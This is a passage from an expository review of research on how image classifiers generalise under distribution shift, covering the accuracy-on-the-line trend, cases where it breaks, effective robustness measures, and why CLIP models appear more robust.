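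The failure on Camelyon17 is more troubling, because medical software will be used under this kind of shift. Camelyon17 contains small image patches of tissue from breast cancer patients at several hospitals, and the model must decide whether a patch contains tumour. The shifted test uses slides from a hospital not included in the training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, chance level for a yes-or-no question, to 95%. Ordinary accuracy therefore can't be used to pick out which of these models will work at a new hospital.

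Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the scatter on Camelyon17, and pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce it. Training on heavily altered copies of the pictures reduced the scatter but did not eliminate it. Miller and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that patches from one slide look alike, so a large test set contains far fewer independent pictures than its size suggests. They imitated this with CIFAR-10 by generating many similar pictures from a few originals, which increased the scatter much more in the test set than in the training set. Some of the scatter on Camelyon17 may therefore come from the test set, but a model that performs at chance level in a new hospital has still failed, whatever the cause of the scatter.

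### When better ordinary accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy

Miller and colleagues found no clear relation on Camelyon17. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) looked at the same data more closely and found that the relation was often negative.

They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer from scratch, using ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained about 24,000 models with a method that trains 24 last layers together and penalises pairs that react to the same image features, so that the layers learn to rely on different ones.

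Teney and colleagues plotted the results separately for each of the ten networks. Among the ordinary models, those trained longer nearly always had slightly higher ordinary accuracy and lower shifted accuracy. The varied models covered a wider range and made the downward slope obvious. In some plots, shifted accuracy first rose with ordinary accuracy and then fell. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the slope vanished and the points formed a vertical band. An earlier large study had reported such a band for this dataset and concluded that there was no trade-off.

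The most visible slopes come from models the researchers trained to be unusual. Among ordinary models, ordinary accuracy varies little, so this experiment is better evidence that a trade-off exists than that developers often run into it. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, with standard training methods on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. They say they can't estimate how common the pattern is.

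Teney and colleagues explain this with spurious features, as in the example of sea turtles and tortoises. A spurious feature, like water behind a turtle, goes with the right answer in the training data but not after the shift. They prove for a simple linear model that using one more spurious feature can lower the error on ordinary data and raise it on shifted data. They expect larger shifts to make more features spurious. A very mild shift like ImageNet-V2 should then give a rising line, a larger one may give scatter or a falling line, and an extreme one should leave every model with low accuracy on the shifted data. They call this ordering informal, and it does not yet include a way to measure the size of a shift beforehand.

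Wrong labels in the training data can even reverse the relation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained small networks on coloured handwritten digits to tell whether a digit was below 5. Colour was a partly reliable clue to the label, and they flipped some of the labels at random. They trained each network until it fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and then tested it on digits with correct labels and a less reliable colour clue. Ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together when few labels were flipped, but one rose as the other fell when many were flipped.

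They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite images from the collection where Miller and colleagues had found a close linear fit. They added a link between region and label, and corrupted each training label with probability 0.5. The relation was inverse among networks that memorised all the corrupted labels. It was positive without label noise, and weaker but still positive among networks whose training stopped before they had memorised all the labels.

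The likely mechanism is that a network can't learn a wrong label from the relevant features, because those point to the right answer. It has to use irrelevant details of the picture, and a shift can change many of these details at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound for a linear classifier that uses $n$ irrelevant features. For pictures that the classifier had correctly put in the positive class, the chance of an error after the shift is at least

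$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{n\,(a\,w_{\min} - C/n)^2}{2 s^2 w_{\max}^2}$$

Here $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest weights on the irrelevant features, $C$ is the classifier's largest decision margin, $s$ is the spread of the shift, and $a$ measures how consistently the shift pushes against the weights. With both weights, $C$ and $s$ equal to 1 and $a = 0.5$, the error is at least 43% for 8 irrelevant features and 99% for 40. More training data doesn't help, because the number of wrong labels to memorise grows with it. In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on unshifted data and lowered it on shifted data.

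This bound and the Gaussian theorem reach opposite conclusions because they assume different kinds of shift. In the Gaussian model the shift direction is random, so its effects through the many weights nearly cancel. Sanyal and colleagues assume that these effects add up. They argue that a shift is unlikely to have exactly zero net effect on a classifier and that a slight bias in one direction is enough. But if that bias shrinks as features are added, as it does for a random direction, the guaranteed error levels off. Their experiments also used far noisier labels than developers would normally accept. The result is a reason for caution about networks that memorise bad data, but it isn't evidence that the ImageNet-V2 line is about to reverse.

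### What an average can hide

Accuracy on a shifted test set is an average over thousands of pictures, so it can rise even if better models do worse on some of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method to search for such pictures. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They used an optimiser to search for the subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest correlation with ordinary accuracy. They chose the subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others.

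The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. Correlation here runs from −1 to 1.

| Shifted test | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one unseen hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
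| Everyday objects from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, a different unseen hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photos from another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the full set of chest X-rays the correlation was 0.86, but on the subset of 55,000, which is 77% of the set, it was −0.60. Both results are possible because a correlation measures how regular a relation is, not its size. If a better model loses one point on the 77% and gains ten points on the remaining 23%, its overall score rises by about 1.5 points. The harm to the larger group may therefore be small for each patient, but we can't determine this from the correlations alone.

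A search for negative correlations will naturally find some, so the results need to be checked against controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method wasn't just collecting impossible or mislabelled cases. The negative correlation for X-rays persisted, though it was weaker, when the models used to choose the subset had entirely different designs from those used to test it, which makes it hard to dismiss the subsets as chance.

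It is less clear what the pictures have in common. For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues compared medical records and found that the better models did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. But one such condition was only modestly more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). They had no such records for most of the other datasets, and automatic descriptions of the pictures gave inconsistent results. A hospital could not easily tell beforehand which of its patients belong to the affected group.

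Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, without training them on these tasks. On the selected subsets, these models had positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness. Either the models had trained on neither of the two distributions being compared, so neither was ordinary data for them, or they may have seen both in the public data they learned from.

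### A straight line as a warning about the test

If spurious features can reverse the relation, a benchmark with a clean rising line may lack the shifts that would expose them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that the linear trend disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the misleading correlation must reverse after the shift or become much weaker relative to the noise. A benchmark with a strong line therefore does not meet the condition, and Salaudeen and colleagues found such a line in most of the leading domain generalization datasets they checked.

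Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case where this would matter. Researchers trained a model to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays. Many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a clue. If X-rays from a second hospital also mostly show treated patients, the clue still works there, and a model that uses it will score well on both tests. It would then miss undiagnosed patients, who are the ones who need it. The article recommends choosing benchmarks that don't show the linear relation, and looking for events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

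The argument is sound for benchmarks meant to test for spurious features, and "misspecified" is a fair description of those, but the argument doesn't apply to every shifted test. Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 to find out whether classifiers had overfitted, and the linear trend answered that question. A developer whose cameras will operate in fog needs to know the error rate in fog, whether or not ordinary accuracy predicts it. The absence of a linear trend doesn't make a benchmark good either, because noisy scores or a test set with few independent pictures can also destroy the trend.

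Work from 2026 suggests testing several strengths of a shift instead of looking for one decisive test set. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers data pooled from several sources, where the mix of labels within each source changes between training and use. It reports worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where a model does worst. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the shift, but the accuracy after the shift varied linearly with the shift's strength. A developer could therefore measure it at a few strengths and extrapolate, provided that the real shift is of the kind tested.

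Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture to named pairs of test sets and to models trained in the standard way on data from the same source as the first set in each pair. Within those limits, accuracy on the first set predicts accuracy on the second well. Failures come from changes in the shift, the models or the pictures being averaged. In ImageNet-V2, none of these has changed much. Its makers copied the original collection procedure, so a spurious feature that helps on the old photos should mostly help on the new ones too.

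## Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

Accuracy on shifted photos depends both on how well a classifier recognises objects in general and on how much of that ability survives the shift. Suppose classifier A is right on 80% of ordinary photos and 75% of shifted ones, while classifier B is right on 90% and 76%. B scores higher on the shifted photos, but its accuracy fell by 14 points and A's fell by only 5. Taori and colleagues, who give this example, would call A the more robust classifier.

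B is still the better choice for shifted photos, because it scores one point higher on them. Researchers separate robustness from accuracy to find out whether a new design or training technique has made classifiers more robust or only more accurate. They have three measures that correct for accuracy: relative mCE, effective robustness and relative robustness.

### Subtracting the error on undamaged photos

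The relative mCE of Hendrycks and Dietterich replaces each error rate with the rise in error caused by the corruption. With $E_{\text{clean}}(f)$ for the error rate on undamaged photos,

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left[E_c(f,s) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)\right]}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left[E_c(\text{AlexNet},s) - E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})\right]}$$

and the relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% to 88.6%, or by 45.1 points. ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to about 70.9%, or by 47.0 points. Dividing 47.0 by 45.1 gives 1.04, so ResNet-50 has a relative corruption error of 104 for Gaussian noise, although its ordinary corruption error is 80.

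| | Error on undamaged photos | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness barely changed and that better accuracy explains most of the improvement in mCE. The raw error rates support the same conclusion. Converting the published ratios back to error rates shows that the average error on damaged photos fell from 78.9% to about 61%, a drop of about 18 points. The error on undamaged photos fell by 19.6 points.

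This finding holds for the designs up to ResNet but not for the last three rows of the table. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on undamaged photos but has a lower mCE, so accuracy can't explain its advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich credit the way DenseNets and ResNeXts combine features from different layers, and found that larger versions of both did even better.

The average also doesn't show that ResNet-50's error rises less than AlexNet's for some corruptions and more for others. Its relative corruption error is 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, but 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic stretching. Mild corruptions count for even more here than in the plain mCE, because AlexNet's error rises by only 13 points for brightness, compared with 49 for impulse noise. Each extra point of error therefore adds 7.7 to a network's score for brightness and 2.0 to its score for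 impulse noise.

Many later papers report only the plain mCE. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which applies shifts such as snow or a cartoon style at gradually increasing strength, still reports a relative corruption error. It finds larger models more robust and attributes part of the difference to their higher ordinary accuracy.

### Distance from the trend

By the relative mCE, two classifiers are equally robust if they lose the same number of points, but classifiers on the same linear trend usually lose different amounts. On ImageNet-V2, AlexNet lost 12.5 points and PNASNet lost 10.7, yet both are almost exactly on the line. A measure based on the drop would rate PNASNet as more robust, even though its smaller drop would be expected of any network with its accuracy.

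Taori and colleagues therefore compare each classifier with the trend. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1$ for ordinary accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ for shifted accuracy and $\beta$ for the fitted trend, which converts an ordinary accuracy into the shifted accuracy to expect from it. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected score:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

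They fit $\beta$ only to standard models, which are trained on the usual ImageNet photos without any robustness technique. They apply the logit transform, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, fit a straight line, and convert the line's predictions back into percentages.

If A and B had been tested on ImageNet-V2, the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to raw percentages would approximate $\beta$ well. It predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B. A's effective robustness is therefore 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points, and B's is 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points.

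A positive $\rho$ doesn't show that a technique was worth applying, because the technique may have made the network worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, which compares a network $f'$ trained with the technique to the same network $f$ without it:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, report results for two ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-R, which contains pictures of artworks and toys. The ordinary model had an accuracy of 36.1%, and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of distorting the training pictures, had an accuracy of 46.8%. The difference, $\tau$, is 10.7 points.

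The two measures are connected. Substituting the definition of $\rho$ into that of $\tau$ gives

$$\tau(f') = \big[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\big] + \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))\big]$$

A technique can raise shifted accuracy by lifting the network further above the trend, or by making it more accurate in general and so moving it along the trend. DeepAugment with AugMix barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary images from ImageNet-R's 200 categories, which was 92.0% with the technique and 92.1% without it. Nearly all of the 10.7-point gain in shifted accuracy must therefore be a gain in $\rho$. Taori and colleagues say a useful technique should have both a positive $\rho$ and a positive $\tau$.

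### Robustness techniques on natural shifts

To find out which techniques meet this standard, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data. These counts add up to 194, not 204. The techniques included training on damaged or restyled pictures, training against gradient-based attacks, and changes to the network's design. The synthetic tests covered 38 corruptions, a version of ImageNet repainted in artistic styles, and four attack settings. The seven natural tests were ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four built from video frames.

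Most techniques gave no robustness on the natural shifts. Training on far more data was the main exception, and an inconsistent one. These are some of the results for different versions of ResNet-50:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions | Accuracy under attack | $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21% | −0.77 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | 26% | −0.53 |
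| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | 34% | −0.08 |
| On four ImageNet-C corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | 23% | 0.05 |
| Against attacks | 62.4% | 32.4% | 60% | 0.53 |

DeepAugment with AugMix adds almost 17 points on corruptions, and training against attacks adds almost 40 points under attack. On ImageNet-V2, $\rho$ changes by at most 1.3 points. Even the largest change is hard to distinguish from chance, because $\rho$ ranges from −0.77 to 0.31 among the study's several ResNet-50s with standard training.

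Taori and colleagues then asked whether models that are more robust to synthetic shifts are also more robust on ImageNet-V2. Excluding the standard models, they found that effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2.

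These two numbers partly reflect how little $\rho$ varies between models. Almost every model in the study has a $\rho$ between −1.4 and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2, and noise from training can explain a fair part of that range. The video tests gave higher correlations. Robustness to corruptions correlated with $\rho$ at 0.61 on single frames from one video collection and 0.52 on another. Robustness to attacks correlated at 0.84 with $\rho$ on a test that uses up to 20 similar neighbouring frames and counts an error if the network gets any of them wrong. That test resembles an attack because each is based on the worst case among small changes.

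Even a fairly strong correlation doesn't mean that training on a corruption will help. Of all the synthetic tests, changed brightness had the highest correlation with $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2, at 0.56, but a ResNet-50 trained on images with changed brightness had a $\rho$ of −0.28. Another network, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost only 1 point on test images altered the same way, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video it lost 18 points, and the ordinary network lost 19.

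Controlling for accuracy can greatly change the correlation between robustness tests. Gu and colleagues earlier reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and robustness on video. Taori and colleagues found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5 using effective robustness, which controls for accuracy. More accurate networks do better on both tests, which would produce a high correlation even if no network were especially robust. Taori and colleagues also used more carefully cleaned videos, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

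### The counterexample of ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R partly to challenge the claim that these techniques don't help with natural shifts. Their DeepAugment randomly disturbs the weights and signals of a second network, designed to compress or sharpen images, then passes each training picture through it. The picture comes out distorted but recognisable. AugMix combines simple edits, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours. ImageNet-R contains no images distorted in these ways, so the 10.7-point gain shows that training on synthetic changes helped with a natural shift.

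Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their study and confirmed the gain. With both techniques, $\rho$ on ImageNet-R was 10.2 points for ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger ResNeXt-101. On the ImageNet-C corruptions, ResNet-50 with both techniques had a $\rho$ of 14.2 points, slightly more than the 13.3 points of a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of those corruptions. But the techniques gave neither network any effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

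Robustness to corruptions also predicts robustness on ImageNet-R better than on ImageNet-V2. The correlation is 0.35 over all non-standard models and 0.76 among those that use a technique other than attack training or extra data.

The two groups disagree less than their papers suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained models on Google StreetView pictures of shop fronts in North America and tested them on shop fronts in France. Error rates roughly doubled, whichever technique they used. They conclude that data augmentation helps when textures and fine image detail change, as in a painting or embroidery, but not when the shift is geographic. Taori and colleagues' claim holds for most of the natural shifts they tested, but ImageNet-R is an exception.

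### How the corrections can mislead

A useless classifier can show no drop in accuracy. One that labels every image "goldfish" is right on 0.1% of ImageNet's validation images, whether or not they are corrupted, so its relative mCE is 0, a perfect score.

Something similar happens with real networks. In Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison, the ResNet-50 trained against attacks had the smallest gap between its error rates on ordinary photos and on ImageNet-R, 43.5 points against 56.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50. But it made more errors than the ordinary network on both the ordinary photos (25.1% against 7.9%) and ImageNet-R (68.6% against 63.9%).

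Effective robustness is harder to inflate, since a weak classifier has to beat other weak classifiers. It can still rise when a change makes a classifier worse, as with the coin flips in the earlier Gaussian example. Training against attacks has a milder version of this effect on the video test with neighbouring frames. ResNet-50s trained this way had an average $\rho$ of 4.3 points and an average $\tau$ of −8.5. If the original network was near the trend, the loss of ordinary accuracy lowered accuracy on the video test by about 13 points, and the technique offset about 4 of them.

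Taori and colleagues therefore also report $\tau$, which has the opposite fault of rising with any gain in general accuracy. It also needs an original network for comparison, so it can't be used to judge a completely new design.

The value of $\rho$ also depends on the baseline. Taori and colleagues chose to fit $\beta$ to standard models, and a different set of models would give a different line. They acknowledge that for some shifts the baseline might also depend on factors other than accuracy, such as the network's design. On one set of single video frames, the fit has an R² of only 0.83, and on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, no line is usable for measuring a distance.

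Predicting accuracy on ImageNet-A from accuracy on ImageNet requires a line with a bend in it. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to filter ImageNet-A's photos score close to chance, while for more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fitted the two ranges separately, and then found that robustness techniques made little difference. A single straight line would have made many ordinary models appear to have large positive or negative effective robustness because of how the test was made.

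### Models trained on different data

The baseline problem becomes serious when models have different training data, because it is then unclear which test measures their ordinary accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* using CLIP, which trains a network to match pictures with their captions. CLIP models can sort photos into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet, and earlier work had reported unusually high effective robustness for them.

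Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned pictures. With ImageNet as the ordinary test and ImageNet-V2 as the shifted one, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line and so appeared more robust. When the researchers replaced the ordinary test with one made from YFCC pictures, using the captions to assign labels, the ImageNet models appeared more robust. A model tends to score lower on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data. This lowers the shifted accuracy expected of it, which raises its $\rho$.

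Their solution is to control for both ordinary tests at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on them, the expected shifted accuracy is

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

where expit reverses the logit. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, and $\rho$ is the distance above or below it. To fit the three numbers $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$, Shi and colleagues trained models on portions of each collection and on mixtures of the two. They did the same with LAION-15M, another set of captioned pictures. The table shows how well each baseline accounts for the shifted accuracy of 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both.

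| Shifted test | R² with ImageNet accuracy only | R² with both accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 |

The CLIP models' apparent robustness almost disappears. Averaged over the four shifted tests, $\rho$ falls from 5.96 points to 0.00 for the LAION models and from 2.59 to 0.77 for the YFCC models.

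The fit improves on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch by far more than adding a variable would explain. Shi and colleagues also checked the plane on downloaded models that they had not used to fit it. For CLIP models trained on LAION by the OpenCLIP project, the average $\rho$ fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. Some models that combine the weights of a CLIP network before and after further training on ImageNet also kept a positive $\rho$, averaging 4.7 points for those that started from a network trained on LAION. Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion from these models because the training distribution of such a combination is unclear.

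A LAION model with a $\rho$ near zero here is still much better at recognising sketches than an ImageNet model of equal ImageNet accuracy. If LAION contains many sketches, accuracy on the LAION test already reflects some skill at recognising them, so controlling for that accuracy removes this skill from $\rho$. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted tests may not be truly shifted for models trained on such large collections. Their result is evidence for the narrower claim that CLIP's training method adds little robustness beyond what its data provide.

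The method also requires an ordinary test for each training set, so outsiders can't apply it to a model whose developer keeps the training data private. For models that share one training set, Shi and colleagues recommend using the single-test version alongside theirs, because the two sometimes rank models differently.

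## Training data as the main source of robustness beyond the trend

Shi and colleagues traced most of CLIP's apparent robustness to its training data. Taori and colleagues had already seen signs of this in ImageNet classifiers. Among models more accurate than a standard ResNet-50, the main ones with positive effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had trained on far more photos than the 1.2 million in ImageNet. (Effective robustness, or $\rho$, is a model's distance above the linear trend.)

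| Model | Extra training data | $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photos from 11,000 categories | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram photos | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million photos from JFT, a private Google collection | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million photos | −0.23 |

These gains are small for so much data. Noisy Student lost 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, where the trend predicts a loss of 8.6. The gains also don't consistently increase with the amount of data, since the ResNet-152 with the highest $\rho$ used far fewer photos than the ResNeXt, and the two JFT models are on opposite sides of the trend. On ImageNet-R, extra data gave some models, but not all, a much larger $\rho$, up to 29.1 points.

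Taori and colleagues then changed the amount of ImageNet data. They trained models on between a half and a thirty-second of the photos and, separately, on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 categories. Accuracy changed each time, but $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2 did not. More photos of the same kind evidently move a model along the line, so the gains in the table probably come from what the extra photos contain. However, the experiments only covered sets smaller than ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues leave open the possibility that size starts to affect $\rho$ when ordinary accuracy is near its maximum.

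### How CLIP classifies without task training

In 2021 a model appeared that was much further from the line. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes a system trained on about 400 million pairs of pictures from the internet and the text that people had posted with them. One network, the image encoder $g$, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another, the text encoder $h$, turns text into a list of the same length. During training, the system gets a picture and 32,768 pieces of text and has to pick the one that belongs to the picture. Training adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs get similar lists and mismatched pairs get different ones.

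To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption $s_j$ for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". For a new picture $x$, the answer is the category whose caption fits best:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_j\ \langle g(x), h(s_j)\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Classifying this way is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task.

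The largest CLIP model happens to have the same ImageNet accuracy as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, so their shifted scores are easy to compare:

| Test | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The difference on ImageNet-A looks the most dramatic, but it exaggerates CLIP's advantage. That test's filter used ResNet-50s, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design with the same training data. CLIP had no such handicap. The ImageNet-V2 result is more telling, because no robustness technique had made much difference there. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the trend for this test as

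$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = 0.9225\cdot\mathrm{logit}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) - 0.4896$$

The logit of 76.2% is 1.164, so the predicted logit is 0.584, which corresponds to 64.2%. The ResNet-101 matches this prediction almost exactly. CLIP's $\rho$ is 5.9 points, nearly three times the best value in Taori and colleagues' table.

OpenAI conjectured that ordinary classifiers do badly on shifted tests because they "cheat", like a student who revises only from past exam papers. CLIP could not do this because it had never trained on the benchmark. But CLIP also differs from an ImageNet classifier in several other ways, any of which could explain its robustness.

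### Captions or pictures

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, the use of captions in training, their use at test time, and the contrastive loss, a training rule that pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. They ruled out size by citing the earlier experiments in which models trained on part of a dataset stayed on the trend line.

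To test whether captions make a network more robust, Fang and colleagues retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photos that came from Flickr. They trained one network on these photos with that text as captions, as in CLIP, and another with the same image encoder on the same photos with ImageNet's labels. Both fell roughly on the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The caption-trained network had 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNet-V2, where Andreassen's formula predicts about 23%. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder, which had learned from all 400 million of CLIP's image-caption pairs, made the network more accurate but no more robust.

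They also tried the reverse, keeping the broader pictures of YFCC-15M and removing nearly all the language. They took a network that had learned from these pictures alone, by matching differently edited copies of the same picture. They then trained it with ordinary labels on the 11% of pictures whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. This network had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the captions had 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

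The remaining candidates did no better. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred caption wordings at test time, including random words. Some raised $\rho$, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

The two main experiments support each other well, since captions without a broader range of images brought no robustness, while a broader range of images with almost no captions did. However, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out that all these networks were quite inaccurate, and it treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as still open. Larger models fit the same pattern. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), zero-shot CLIP models are robust to the ImageNet shifts when trained on any of six web datasets, including one of 2 billion image-text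 pairs, but not when trained on ImageNet photos with captions.

Fang and colleagues attribute the effect to the greater diversity of web pictures. Their experiments show that replacing ImageNet with YFCC matters, but the two collections also differ in many other ways, such as how people chose the photos. The choice of web collection matters as well. Two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on OpenAI's data and one on the public LAION-400M collection, have similar ImageNet accuracy (63.4% and 62.9%). OpenAI's model scores 31.4% on ImageNet-A and the LAION model 21.6%, but the LAION model is ahead on ImageNet-Sketch, 49.4% to 42.3%. This suggests that each collection improves robustness to particular shifts more than robustness in general.

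### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a broadly trained network, which means training it further on data for their own task. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness, $\rho$, after every pass through the data while training networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Networks that started from random weights stayed near the line throughout. Fine-tuned networks, which had first trained on a larger dataset, rose above the line, peaked partway through, and then fell back toward it. They ended on the line for ImageNet-V2 but kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

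During this decline, the networks' ordinary and shifted accuracy both kept rising, but shifted accuracy rose more slowly than the trend predicts. A developer who stops at the peak of $\rho$ therefore gets a less accurate model on both tests.

The peak was higher for larger networks and for broader pretraining data. It also rose with the share of JFT used in pretraining, up to a point. This doesn't necessarily contradict Taori and colleagues' finding that the amount of ImageNet data doesn't matter, because Andreassen and colleagues varied the data from a different collection than the one used for the ordinary test. They also matched JFT's categories to ImageNet's and ran a JFT network on ImageNet without fine-tuning. It had about as much effective robustness as CLIP, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. The JFT network had learned from category labels, so this is further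 evidence that captions are not essential.

Mania and Sra's argument implies that a model can depart from the trend line only if it correctly classifies photos that comparable models get wrong. Andreassen and colleagues found models that do this. All of their standard models misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test photos. A network trained on JFT got about a tenth of these right (237 photos across 198 categories), and zero-shot CLIP got about 8% right. The researchers looked through all 237 photos and saw no pattern.

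Three attempts to stop the decline in $\rho$ during fine-tuning failed. One possible cause of the decline is forgetting. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet dropped from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while learning CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet photos into the fine-tuning data kept its accuracy at 63%, but $\rho$ fell just as before. Reusing ImageNet's category names for the CIFAR-10 pictures didn't help, and neither did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

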